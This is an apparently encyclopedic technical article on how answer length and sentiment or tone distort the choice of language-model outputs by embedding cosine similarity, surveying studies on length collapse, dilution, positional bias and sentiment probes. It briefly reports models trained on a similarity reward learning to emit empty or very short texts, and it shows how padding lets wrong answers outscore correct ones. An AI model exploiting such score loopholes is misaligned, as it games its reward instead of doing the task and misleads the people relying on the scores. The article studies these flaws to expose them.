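# Length and Sentiment Confounds When Model Outputs Are Selected by Embedding Similarity

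## What selecting outputs by embedding similarity involves

Selection by embedding similarity chooses one answer from several that a language model has written to the same prompt. A second, usually much smaller model, called an encoder, turns each answer into an embedding. An embedding is a vector, or long list of numbers, computed so that texts with related meanings get nearby vectors. A scoring rule then rates each answer by how close its vector is to a target, such as the vector of an answer that a person has already approved, and the method keeps the answer with the highest score.

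Embedding similarity can reflect things other than an answer's quality. Two answers with the same content may get different vectors because one is longer or friendlier, and the selection rule may then favour one of them for that reason alone. Researchers have rarely measured either effect in selectors that use embedding similarity. Most of the evidence comes from related work on document search, clustering and people's preferences between answers.

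### From many candidates to one

In the general scheme, called best-of-N, a model generates N candidate answers (the candidate pool), and a selector scores them and keeps one. In *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) sampled ten candidates per question, leaving the model's randomness on so that the candidates differed. They extracted the final answer from each candidate, encoded it as a vector with a small sentence encoder, rescaled every vector to length one and picked the candidate whose vector was nearest to the centre of the pool.

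The method is attractive because the pool of outputs often contains a better answer than the model's first try. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, a perfect selector would have scored 79.6% on average over five benchmarks. Choosing the most likely next token at every step scored 53.8%, and the basic selector of Nguyen and colleagues scored 57.0%. Sampling more candidates doesn't guarantee a better result, however, since with Llama3.2-3B, another small model, that selector scored 56.7%, slightly below the 58.3% from choosing the most likely tokens.

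Embedding the full reasoning instead of the final answer lowered accuracy. The paper attributes this to shared openings and redundant steps, which make the vectors hard to tell apart. This matters for open-ended tasks, because an essay or a reply to a customer has no short final answer to extract, so the encoder has to process the whole text, whatever its length or style.

### How an encoder makes a vector

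An encoder splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network then computes a vector for each token, which also depends on the surrounding tokens. A pooling step reduces these vectors to a single vector for the text. Mean pooling averages them. The alternative is to use the vector of one token, which can be a special marker at the start of the text, an end marker, or the last token of the text itself, whose vector can summarise everything before it. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) compared these options on models without further training and found that an added end marker consistently did worse than the plain last token.

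Mean pooling averages the vectors of all tokens, including filler. Twenty polite words in a forty-word reply supply half of the vectors being averaged.

Pooling alone doesn't place related texts close together. Contrastive training does most of that work, and *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), a survey, describes it as the widely accepted training objective. Each training example contains a text *q*, a related text *d⁺* and a number of unrelated texts *d⁻*. In its basic form, the loss that training reduces is

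$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^{+})/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^{+})/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s(q,d^{-}_k)/\tau}}$$

where *s* measures similarity and the temperature *τ* sets how sharply differences count. The loss shrinks when the related pair moves together and the unrelated pairs move apart. The unrelated texts often come free, since the other texts in the same training batch can serve. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), which describes a widely used family of encoders, adds "hard negatives", unrelated texts that are difficult to distinguish from the right match.

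The training pairs therefore determine what counts as "related", and anything that helps to match them can be encoded in the vectors. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) argue that encoders pick up incidental signals such as source and language because these occur often in training and help to reduce the loss. They embedded summaries of the same Swiss court cases in German and French. The two languages separated almost exactly along the direction in which the vectors varied most, even though the cases were identical.

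### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The denominator divides out each vector's geometric length, so the result depends only on the angle between them. The value can range from −1 to 1, but *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) notes that text embeddings mostly give values between 0 and 1 in practice. A vector's geometric length has no fixed relation to the number of words in the text. Dividing by it does not remove the influence of word count, because extra words can also change the vector's direction.

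The same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity in different encoders. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) ran six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another, but the six ordered the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations to the human ratings between 0.81 and 0.86. An inflated scale doesn't harm a selector that keeps the top candidate, because it uses only the order, but a fixed threshold chosen for one encoder won't be equally strict with another.

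### Four kinds of selector

Selectors differ mainly in what they compare the candidates with.

Some selection methods measure how close each output is to a reference, either one trusted text or the average embedding of several exemplars. Cosine similarity is the most common way to compare sentence embeddings when researchers evaluate generated text, according to *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025).

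A good-minus-bad selector scores each output by its similarity to good exemplars minus its similarity to bad ones. The idea goes back to Rocchio's algorithm in document search. *Dynamic Query Modification for Binary Locality Sensitive Hashing* (2026) describes the algorithm as moving a query toward the centre of the documents a user marked relevant and away from the centre of the rest.

Consensus selection keeps the candidate closest to the centre of the pool of candidates, so it needs no outside target. It relies on right answers agreeing with one another more than wrong ones do, but Nguyen and colleagues concede that wrong answers produced by the same flaw in reasoning can also cluster tightly.

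Similarity can also serve as a training reward. The developer scores a model's outputs by their cosine similarity to a target, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Any trait that raises the score becomes a lasting tendency of the model, whereas selection affects only one choice at a time.

The target for such a reward does not have to come from a person. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) uses a stronger model's output as the target, and *RLNVR* (2025) scores a new post by its similarity to earlier posts, weighted by how well those posts had performed.

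Training a model on a similarity score tends to expose what else the score responds to, because the model drifts toward whatever earns reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a model on Tibetan with cosine similarity to a reference text as the main reward. Their encoder was multilingual, so an answer that mixed languages could still score well, and they added a separate check that the output kept to one script. Liu, Agarwal and May (2024), in *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization*, rewarded rewrites for closeness to a target author's style and distance from the original author's. In preliminary runs, some models learned to produce only empty or very short texts, so the researchers added a penalty for any difference in length between the rewrite and its source.

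Another correction addresses the high similarity among texts of the same type. In *Shaping Explanations* (2025), the cosines between explanations were generally high, so the reward is the cosine to the reference minus the cosine to an average text, and the difference is multiplied by four to fill the range from 0 to 1. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses the same design for statements of group consensus, with the average of 3,000 statements as the baseline. Subtracting the average discounts what the texts have in common, but it probably doesn't remove the effect of length differences between outputs. If the reference is longer than the average text, a long output may still score higher.

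### Why people use them

The usual argument for selecting outputs by embedding similarity is low cost. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) puts embedding models at 10 to 100 times cheaper than calls to a large language model. Unlike a reward model, an encoder also needs no training on human ratings. And since the selector works on finished text, it can handle a "black-box" model offered only over the internet. Nguyen and colleagues tested their selector on a commercial model from Cohere and got an average of 45.4% over four benchmarks, compared with 44.2% for taking the most frequent answer.

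*CheckEmbed* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for the accuracy of embedding similarity. Its method computes one vector per whole answer and treats agreement between repeated answers as a sign of reliability. On 238 generated biographies in which people had marked the errors, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the human labels. GPT-4o's judgments of the same texts had a correlation of 0.39, though a judge from 2024 is a weak stand-in for current ones.

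Methods that need less computation than comparing embeddings sometimes select better outputs. *ModeX* (2026), which selects the most typical candidate in a pool, generally got better results by counting shared word sequences than by comparing embeddings, although both did better than a single sample. The paper acknowledges that embeddings from stronger encoders could work better than word-sequence counts where good answers vary a lot in wording.

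### Related is not the same as correct

A high cosine similarity is evidence that two texts discuss similar things in similar words, so a wrong answer can also score high against a correct reference. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) compared five correct statements of one physical relationship, each worded differently, with three near-copies of each that contained a conceptual error. Each correct statement was closer in the embedding space to its own three flawed copies than to the other correct statements. A selector that used one of the correct statements as its reference would therefore tend to prefer a flawed near-copy to a correct answer worded differently.

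Shared words can make embedding similarity misleading even in very short texts. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) compared embedding scores with a language model's scores for guesses at a hidden topic. When the topic was "Halo Effect in Marketing", the guess "Halo" scored 3.54 with embeddings and 1 with the language model. When the topic was "Oracle of Delphi", the guess "Pythia" scored 2.73 with embeddings and 5 with the language model.

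However, *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) found evidence that the cosine similarity between solutions to competition maths problems follows the reasoning, not only surface features such as length and formatting. A language-model judge, asked whether pairs of solutions took the same approach, agreed with the cosine ranking on 83.9% of pairs. The agreement is high, but the pairs came from the most similar and least similar thirds, which leaves out the close calls. Two solutions can also share an approach and both be wrong.

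Embedding similarity carries some information about quality, but how much depends on the task. For code review comments, *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) found a correlation of 0.38 between human scores and embedding similarity to a reference comment. The correlation was 0.22 for BLEU, an older measure that counts shared word sequences. Even at 0.38, other attributes can still have a large influence on which candidate is selected.

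### What makes length or tone a confound

A confound is an attribute that moves the selector's score without being the quality that the designer wants to measure. For length and tone the causal picture is small:

```
quality ──┐
length  ──┼──> vector ──> score ──> answer kept
tone    ──┘
```

An answer's content, length and sentiment all affect its embedding vector. The score depends on the answer only through that vector, so you can't tell from the score alone which of the three raised it.

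Fan and colleagues put the same idea in algebra. They model an embedding *X* as a sum,

$$X = B_z Z + B_c C + B_u U + \varepsilon$$

in which *Z* is the content of interest, *C* the confounders that the analyst knows about, *U* those that nobody has recorded, and *ε* noise. The *B* matrices set how strongly each one shows up in the vector. The dot product of two such sums contains a term for content against content, which is the one the analyst wants, along with terms for content against confounder, confounder against confounder and so on. Their confounders were source and language; putting length and tone in that position is a reasonable extension, but it is an extension. They also assume that the components are uncorrelated. In a pool of answers that assumption often fails, because a thorough answer usually needs more words. A selector that simply likes long answers can then look accurate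 until someone gives it padded ones.

Sentiment here means the positive or negative evaluation that a text expresses, and tone means the emotional manner of the answer, whatever its content. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how to return a broken kettle, and it replies, "We can't refund this, because the return period has ended." The content is negative, but the bot can deliver it sympathetically or curtly. A selector with cheerful exemplars might score both versions lower for their sentiment, or only the curt one for its tone. The first fault could lead it to select a reply that falsely promises a refund.

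Sometimes designers want to select for tone. *EmoStance* (2026) samples several replies in a conversation, estimates the emotional orientation of each and favours those closest to the intended orientation. Tone is not a confound in this case, but it becomes one when the selector is supposed to judge whether a reply is correct.

Extra length can likewise be useful or padding. If a second reply adds the return address and the deadline, the customer needs that information, and a selector ought to reward the extra words. Three more sentences of thanks and reassurance would be padding, because they add no relevant content. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (2023) used a consensus score based on shared tokens, under which candidates with more unique tokens could score higher. Results got worse when normalisation removed that advantage, which suggests that some of the additional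 length was useful. As a control for length alone, the study also tested picking the longest candidate.

A little padding can change a sentence's embedding more than a change of meaning does. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants which says that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 between the two versions, while negating one of the sentences gave a cosine of 0.98.

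## How text length changes embedding similarity

Length affects embedding similarity in two opposing ways. Two long texts on different subjects tend to have a higher cosine similarity than two short ones. But extra text can lower an answer's cosine similarity to a short reference, because the added sentences dilute the ones that match. Which effect is larger depends mostly on the encoder and on the text the selector compares candidates with.

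### The same texts at different lengths

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and computed the average cosine between comments at each length. The average rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150 with BGE, an encoder trained for sentence similarity, and from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, a general language model without such training. It stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with mpnet, another sentence encoder. Training for sentence similarity therefore doesn't always prevent length effects, though some encoders show almost none on this test.

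The likely cause is anisotropy, meaning that many encoders produce vectors that all point partly in the same direction. Random pairs of comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.924 with DeBERTa and 0.520 with BGE, but only 0.111 with mpnet. Longer comments also lay closer to the shared direction, with a correlation between closeness and log length of 0.60 for BGE and 0.52 for DeBERTa.

This effect had already produced a misleading finding. In an earlier study, Liu used DeBERTa to compare comments on two political forums and reported that conservatives' comments had become more alike after late 2022. Those comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, so their average cosine similarity fell and then levelled off. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, the substitutes reproduced 81% of the reported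 difference between conservatives and liberals.

A common correction for anisotropy is to subtract the average vector from every embedding. With DeBERTa, this replaced the old length effect with a different one. The average cosine was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150.

*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with another encoder. It correlated each of the 368 numbers in the vector with a text's length relative to its original, over 4,410 examples. The correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2, which the paper considered unlikely to shift the cosine much. This doesn't follow, because a cosine sums over all the numbers and many weak effects can add up. The spread is also much wider than chance alone would give, which is about 0.015 if the examples were independent. The paper's second check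 is better evidence, because it found no strong correlation between length and the main directions in which the vectors varied.

### Length Collapse

In *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) named the crowding of long texts Length Collapse and traced it to self-attention. Self-attention is how tokens influence one another inside an encoder. It replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the token vectors in the text, passed through a learned matrix.

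The weights are positive and add up to one, so each round of averaging tends to make the token vectors more alike. In the language of signal processing, attention acts as a low-pass filter: it keeps the part of the signal that is constant across the tokens and weakens the part that varies from token to token. The paper limits how much variation can survive one layer:

$$\|HC[SA(X)]\|_F \le \sigma_a \, \|W_V\|_2 \, \|HC[X]\|_F$$

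Here *X* holds the token vectors that enter the layer, *SA(X)* holds those that leave it, *HC* extracts the variation between tokens, and *W_V* is the learned matrix. The factor *σ_a* comes from the attention weights, and a smaller value means less variation gets through.

Length enters through *σ_a*. If the scores behind the attention weights behave like normally distributed random numbers with variance *σ_s²*, then for a text of *n* tokens

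$$\sigma_a \le \sqrt{\frac{n}{2\sqrt{1+e^{-2\sigma_s^2}}\,(n-1)^{3/2}+1}}$$

For long texts, the right-hand side falls roughly as the inverse fourth root of *n*, so going from 100 to 500 tokens lowers it by about a third. A falling upper limit doesn't prove that *σ_a* itself falls, but Zhou and colleagues measured *σ_a* in an encoder's final layer and found that it did. Other parts of the network can preserve some variation, but Zhou and colleagues argue that the amount doesn't depend on length.

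This only makes the tokens within one text more alike. For two different texts to be close together, their averages must also be similar, and the paper assumes that natural texts have similar average word vectors. To check this, the researchers averaged BGE's raw word vectors without attention, and the similarity between texts still rose with length. This supports the assumption but also suggests that plain averaging causes part of the collapse. As evidence that attention is the main cause, the paper reports that a text of one repeated token grows more similar to a text of a different repeated token as both get longer.

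Zhou and colleagues grouped film reviews by length and classified them using their embeddings. With BGE, accuracy was 75.6% for reviews under 100 tokens and 59.0% for reviews of 400 to 499 tokens. This comparison doesn't show that length caused the whole 16.6-point drop, since long reviews may be harder to classify for other reasons, such as weighing good points against bad.

The proposed remedy, TempScale, divides the attention scores by a number below one before the encoder turns them into weights. This sharpens the weights, so each token's representation draws on fewer other tokens and stays more distinct. The method needs no retraining. The average gain was 0.94% over five encoders and 43 datasets, and 1.10% on LongEmbed, a set of search tasks with long documents.

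These are relative gains and amount to less than a point in most cases. BGE's average score rose from 50.28 to 50.63. On sentence similarity, the task closest to output selection, the average gain was only 0.14%, and BGE's score fell from 75.88 to 75.68. The researchers chose the best setting for each encoder using results from a single task. TempScale's gains fit the theory, but they are too small to show that attention causes most of the trouble with long texts.

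### Shifts of meaning within a text

Longer texts usually have more varied content, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* that this affects embedding similarity more than length itself. They lengthened the same sentences by repeating each one, joining it to the sentences that followed it, or joining it to random sentences from the same collection. In a collection of research abstracts embedded with BGE, going from one sentence to ten random ones reduced the average distance between embeddings about three times as much as repeating one sentence ten times. Joining consecutive sentences had an intermediate effect.

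The paper gives an exact formula for the dilution. Suppose a text has *k* sentences, each with a vector of length one, and the text's vector is their average. If *D* is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the sentences, then the average distance from the text's vector to its own sentences is

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,D}$$

If a text's vector is the average of its sentence vectors, a text of two unrelated sentences (cosine zero) has a cosine of 0.71 to each, and a text of ten has a cosine of 0.32 to each. If all ten sentences mean the same, the cosine stays at one. Actual encoders process the whole text at once instead of averaging sentence vectors, but the relationship held well when Gao and colleagues tested it with BGE on groups of ten sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between *D* and the measured distance.

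Averaging also explains why long, varied texts resemble one another. Suppose two random sentences have a cosine of 0.1 on average. If you average ten sentences into one vector and ten others into a second, the cosine between the two vectors is about 0.53, because the unrelated parts of the sentences largely cancel out while the small part they share remains.

Gao and colleagues then used 1,000 single sentences as search queries and checked whether each query's nearest neighbour stayed the same after they lengthened the texts. It almost always did when they repeated the same sentence, but about 70% of the time when they joined consecutive or random sentences, and less often as the texts grew. The design exaggerates this loss, because each query sentence appears in several of the joined texts, and any of them could reasonably rank first. The distance measurements don't have this problem, and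 they are good evidence that changes of subject cause most of the crowding, although repetition alone also caused a little.

For output selection, this suggests that padding that changes the subject, such as a disclaimer or an offer of other services, will move an answer's vector more than padding that restates the point. The same effect may also contribute to the poor results Nguyen and colleagues got from embedding whole reasoning traces.

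### Repeating a text many times

Repeating a text makes it longer without adding meaning, so ideally its embedding wouldn't change. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, trained MiniLM, a small encoder, on pairs of duplicate questions, which averaged about 14 tokens. The trained encoder gave "What is NLP?" and "What is computer vision?" a cosine similarity of 0.06, which rose to 0.42 when each question was repeated 100 times. For a related pair, about natural language processing and computational linguistics, repetition raised the similarity from 0.50 to 0.63. The gap between the related and unrelated pairs therefore shrank from 0.44 to 0.21.

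Part of their explanation is that the encoder places a special marker at the start of every text, and repeating the text does not copy the marker. Suppose the marker receives 50% of the attention, an important word 30%, and the remaining words 20%. With 100 copies of the text, the marker's share falls to about 1%, while the copies of the important word together receive 59% and those of the other words 40%. The important word gains the most, so the other tokens' vectors move further toward it. This explains why the tokens within a text become more alike, but not why two different questions do.

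The lengths of an encoder's training texts may explain the rest of the effect. Before MiniLM was trained on short questions, repeating the texts in a pair lowered their similarity. After that training, its vectors were spread out for short texts but crowded together for repeated ones. Xiao and colleagues conclude that contrastive training spreads vectors evenly only for texts within the range of lengths used in that training. An encoder trained mostly on single sentences could therefore be a poor choice for comparing replies of several paragraphs.

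The researchers also trained an encoder to treat a text and its repeated copy as a match. On 14 search datasets, the encoder averaged 0.259 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the first ten results are ordered. A standard method called SimCSE averaged 0.220. The new encoder was also trained on longer inputs, which may account for some of the gain.

A hundred copies is an extreme test. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, ten copies rarely changed the nearest neighbour, so a reply that makes the same point twice is probably not much of a concern.

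### Extra weight for the opening

The effect of padding also depends on where it appears. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless Latin filler at the start, middle or end of documents and compared each new embedding with the original. They grouped the encoders by positional encoding, the method a model uses to represent token order. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the two embeddings when the filler was about a fifth as long as the document.

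| Positional encoding | Filler at the start | Filler at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute (a vector for each position) | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary (vectors rotated by position) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| ALiBi (attention adjusted by distance) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

Some of this difference may come from how the researchers shortened texts that were too long for an encoder. They cut off the end, which could remove filler placed there and make that filler look harmless. Filler at the start would instead cause them to cut the end of the original document.

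In a second test, the researchers reconstructed each document's embedding as a weighted sum of its sentences' embeddings. These sums accounted for 87.6% of the variation on average. Earlier sentences received larger weights even after the sentences were shuffled, so writers' habit of putting important things first can't explain the pattern. However, the correlations between position and weight were weak, at −0.13 for absolute position encodings, −0.12 for rotary and −0.08 for ALiBi.

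Lee and colleagues suspect that encoders give openings extra weight because training cuts long texts off at the end, which gives the encoders more practice with openings. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) also found evidence that training is responsible. It moved a relevant passage through ten positions in a document and recorded the cosine similarity at each. When ModernBERT was trained one way, the similarity was highest with the passage first and varied by 0.0215 across the ten positions. With a second training method it was highest at the ninth position, and with a third it varied by only 0.0019.

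A long greeting may therefore affect selection more than a sign-off of the same length, though the difference could be very small with a well-trained encoder.

### When shorter texts score higher

In document search, extra text often lowers a document's similarity score. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied dense retrievers, search systems that compare a query's embedding with those of documents. They built 250 controlled pairs in which one document was a single sentence containing the answer and the other was the same sentence followed by more text from its source. For the query "What series is Lost Verizon part of?", the short document contains only the statement that it is an episode of *The Simpsons*, and the long one adds a description of the plot.

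When a short document and a longer one both answered the query, the retrievers consistently scored the short one higher. The researchers tested this with a paired t-test, which divides the average difference in score by its standard error, and this preference was among the strongest they found. They attribute it to dilution, because the additional sentences reduce how much the answer contributes to the vector.

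Longer documents also mention the subject of the query more often, which can hide the penalty for length. When Fayyaz and colleagues separated the two factors, scores fell as documents got longer and rose as they mentioned the subject more often. Padding that repeats the customer's product or problem could therefore raise a score even where other padding lowers it.

In their hardest test, the correct document had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. The competing document was short, named the subject repeatedly and did not contain the answer. The best model chose the correct document in 8.0% of cases, and Dragon+, one of the stronger retrievers on an ordinary benchmark, did so in 1.2%. The test combines length, position and repetition, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

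Zhou and colleagues offer another reason why short documents rank highest. Long documents cluster near the centre of the embedding space, while short ones are more spread out and can land very close to a query or very far from it. A rule that keeps only the highest-scoring text would then pick short texts more often, even if they were no closer to the query on average.

Machine translation metrics can also give longer texts lower scores. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied quality-estimation metrics, which rate a translation without using a reference translation. The researchers took professional translations in ten language pairs and joined one to five consecutive segments, which lengthens the text without adding errors. On a 100-point scale, scores fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points with MetricX-24 and by 1.5 to 5.6 with CometKiwi. These metrics are trained scoring models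 or prompted language models, so the results don't transfer directly to cosine similarity.

They also compared shorter and longer translations of the same passage that two bilingual raters had agreed were equal in quality. An unbiased metric would choose the shorter translation half the time. MetricX-24 chose it in 56.0% of cases for translations out of English and 51.7% for translations into English. CometKiwi chose it in 50.4% and 60.4%, respectively. The rates varied widely between languages, and CometKiwi chose the shorter translation in 75.7% of cases from Japanese into English.

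The length bias appears to come from the training data, in which long translations without errors are rare. Larger versions of MetricX-24 were no less biased, but training the metric to predict errors per unit of length reduced the bias. Giving it a reference translation also helped, perhaps because the reference shows how long a good translation should be.

### Cosine and dot product

An older rule of thumb is that the similarity function determines which document lengths a retriever favours. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for search systems, compared two models trained alike except for the similarity function. The model trained with cosine similarity tended to retrieve shorter documents, and the one trained with the dot product tended to retrieve longer ones. The reasoning is that the dot product doesn't divide out a vector's geometric length, so a document can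 score higher because its vector is longer.

Later results don't support this as a general rule. *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (2021) trained retrievers of several sizes with cosine similarity. On six datasets, the larger models retrieved longer documents. The largest model's results were on average twice as long as the smallest model's on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments, but much shorter on a collection of COVID-19 papers. The preference for short documents that Fayyaz and colleagues found also appeared in dot-product scores, where the rule predicts a preference for long ones.

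Many selectors rescale every vector to length one before comparing them. Dot product and cosine similarity then give identical scores, though the choice of function during training can still affect the encoder's vectors.

### Multi-vector models

Some retrievers keep a vector for every token instead of pooling them into one. The usual score, called MaxSim, finds the most similar document token for each query token and adds up these best matches:

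$$S(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j \; q_i \cdot d_j$$

In a causal model, a token's vector does not depend on later tokens, so adding text to the end of a document leaves the earlier vectors unchanged and gives each query token more possible matches. Each query token's maximum similarity stays the same or rises, so the sum of these maximums cannot fall, whether or not the new text is relevant.

In *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, Edy, Conti and Macé (2026) pooled 13 search datasets into one collection of 56,718 passages and estimated how much including a passage lowered nDCG@10, depending on its length. They used a permutation test, which breaks any link between length and harm, to calculate the 90% interval expected for each length group if length made no difference.

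Longer passages almost always did more harm with jina-embeddings-v4, a causal multi-vector model. With Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a causal single-vector model, the harm stayed inside the interval at all lengths. With two bidirectional multi-vector models, in which added text changes the vectors of earlier tokens, the harm fell outside the interval only for very short passages, which did less harm than expected, and very long ones, which did more.

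The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the scoring method, but the results agree with the theory. If a selector used MaxSim with a causal model and the reference as the query, adding any number of wrong statements to the end of a candidate would not lower its score.

### Why the reference decides the direction

An example shows how padding can raise a single-vector score in one case and lower it in another. Let *c* be a unit vector for the correct content and *f* a unit vector for filler, such as thanks and reassurance. The two are orthogonal, so their cosine is zero. A text that is half content and half filler has the vector (*c* + *f*)/√2. A wrong answer has the content *w*, whose cosine is 0.6 with *c* and zero with *f*.

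When half of the reference is filler, a concise correct answer scores 1/√2, or 0.71. A padded wrong answer scores (0.6 + 1)/2, or 0.80, because its filler matches the reference's filler. When the reference is concise, the correct answer scores 1.00 and the padded wrong answer scores 0.42.

| Answer | Half-filler reference | Concise reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concise and correct | 0.71 | 1.00 |
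| Padded and correct | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Concise and wrong | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Padded and wrong | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The half-filler reference makes the selector choose a wrong answer over a correct one because of padding alone. A concise reference can also make it choose a concise wrong answer over a padded correct one, which would happen here if *w* had a cosine of 0.75 to *c*.

A search query resembles the concise reference, which fits the preference for short documents in search. Exemplars from a company's past support emails may be closer to the half-filler reference. In this example, the padded wrong answer scores higher than the concise correct one once filler makes up more than about 45% of the reference.

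The example treats a text's vector as a simple average of its parts. This is a fair approximation, given how well Lee and colleagues could reconstruct document embeddings from sentences, but it leaves out the extra weight of openings. The example also assumes that the answer and the reference contain the same filler. If the cosine between their fillers is below about 0.81, the concise correct answer also wins when the reference is half filler. Stock phrases of thanks and apology could easily exceed that threshold, but two unrelated digressions probably wouldn't.

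## How sentiment and tone affect embedding similarity

An embedding usually encodes a text's sentiment, but the cosine similarity between two embeddings depends on it only weakly. A selector can therefore fail to detect when an answer's verdict is the opposite of the reference's. Tone may still affect which answer is selected, because a friendly or emotional tone changes many words, while reversing a verdict can change just one.

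### Sentiment in the vector and in the cosine

The most detailed measurements come from *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Moghadasi, 2026), a single-author preprint. Moghadasi used eleven encoders released between 2021 and 2026 to embed sentences from two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and MR, and then tested the vectors in several ways. Every sentence in these collections is labeled positive or negative.

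One test used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on embeddings, to predict sentiment. After training on 4,000 SST-2 sentences, the probe labelled between 77.4% and 91.3% of new sentences correctly, depending on the encoder, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Another test measured how much the cosine itself changes with sentiment. The Attribute Alignment Gap (AAG) is the average cosine between texts that share a label minus the average cosine between texts that don't:

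$$AAG = \underset{y_i = y_j}{\mathbb{E}}[\cos(e_i, e_j)] \; - \underset{y_i \neq y_j}{\mathbb{E}}[\cos(e_i, e_j)]$$

Here *e_i* is the embedding of sentence *i*, *y_i* is its label, and 𝔼 is the average over all such pairs. In both collections, the AAG for sentiment was between 0.003 and 0.064.

For each test sentence, Moghadasi also ranked all the others by cosine similarity and checked whether those with the same sentiment came first. Mean average precision (MAP) summarises the result, with 100 for a perfect ranking and about 50 for a random one when the two labels are equally common. The table gives the SST-2 results for six of the encoders.

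| Encoder | Year | Probe accuracy | AAG | MAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniLM | 2021 | 77.4% | 0.015 | 54.8 |
| E5-large | 2022 | 89.7% | 0.023 | 72.2 |
| BGE-large | 2023 | 86.8% | 0.060 | 73.0 |
| Arctic-large | 2024 | 82.2% | 0.005 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 2025 | 91.3% | 0.029 | 64.3 |
| Harrier-0.6B | 2026 | 90.8% | 0.034 | 73.6 |

The proposed explanation is that sentiment accounts for a small part of the variation between vectors. Moghadasi drew a line from the average negative vector to the average positive one and computed the share of the total variance that lies along it. The share was 2.4% for MiniLM, 4.3% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, 6.6% for Harrier-0.6B and 6.7% for E5-large. A probe can use that direction alone, whereas cosine similarity depends on every direction. These shares somewhat overstate the role of sentiment because sentences with the same label also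 vary along the line.

The AAG has a simple geometric meaning. If the two labels are equally common and *μ₊* and *μ₋* are the average vectors of the positive and negative texts, then

$$AAG = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|^2$$

because the average cosine within a class is the squared length of that class's average vector, and the average cosine between the classes is the dot product of the two averages. An AAG of 0.029 therefore puts the averages 0.24 apart. Two unit vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart, so the distance is modest, but it is less negligible than the squared figure suggests.

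### Why a small AAG can mislead

Sentiment can influence a ranking even when the AAG is close to zero. On SST-2, Harrier-0.6B had an AAG of 0.034 but a MAP of 73.6, far above the 50 that a random order would give. In the published SST-2 figures for the eleven encoders, MAP has a correlation of 0.77 with probe accuracy and 0.71 with the AAG, which contradicts Moghadasi's claim that MAP follows the AAG and not probe accuracy.

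The AAG is also hard to compare between encoders, because their cosines are on different scales. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* reports that 82.6% of E5's cosines on a standard set of sentence pairs reached 0.8. When cosines are that close together, a difference of 0.02 can change a text's rank a lot. Moghadasi acknowledges the problem and suggests that normalising the measure would help.

The preprint compared nine attributes across three encoders, including news topic, emotion, irony and stance on climate change. Probes on Harrier-0.6B were 62.9 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common label for news topic, and 35.6 points more accurate for a six-way emotion label. No attribute had an AAG above 0.080 with any of the three encoders. For E5-large, the AAG was 0.020 for news topic, slightly lower than the 0.023 for sentiment on SST-2. Encoders clearly do place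 texts on the same topic close together, so an AAG of about 0.02 doesn't prove that cosine similarity is unaffected by an attribute.

Probes on Harrier-0.6B embeddings could not identify offensiveness or hate speech better than chance. A low AAG for those attributes may mean only that the embeddings lack the information, so AAG needs to be used alongside a probe.

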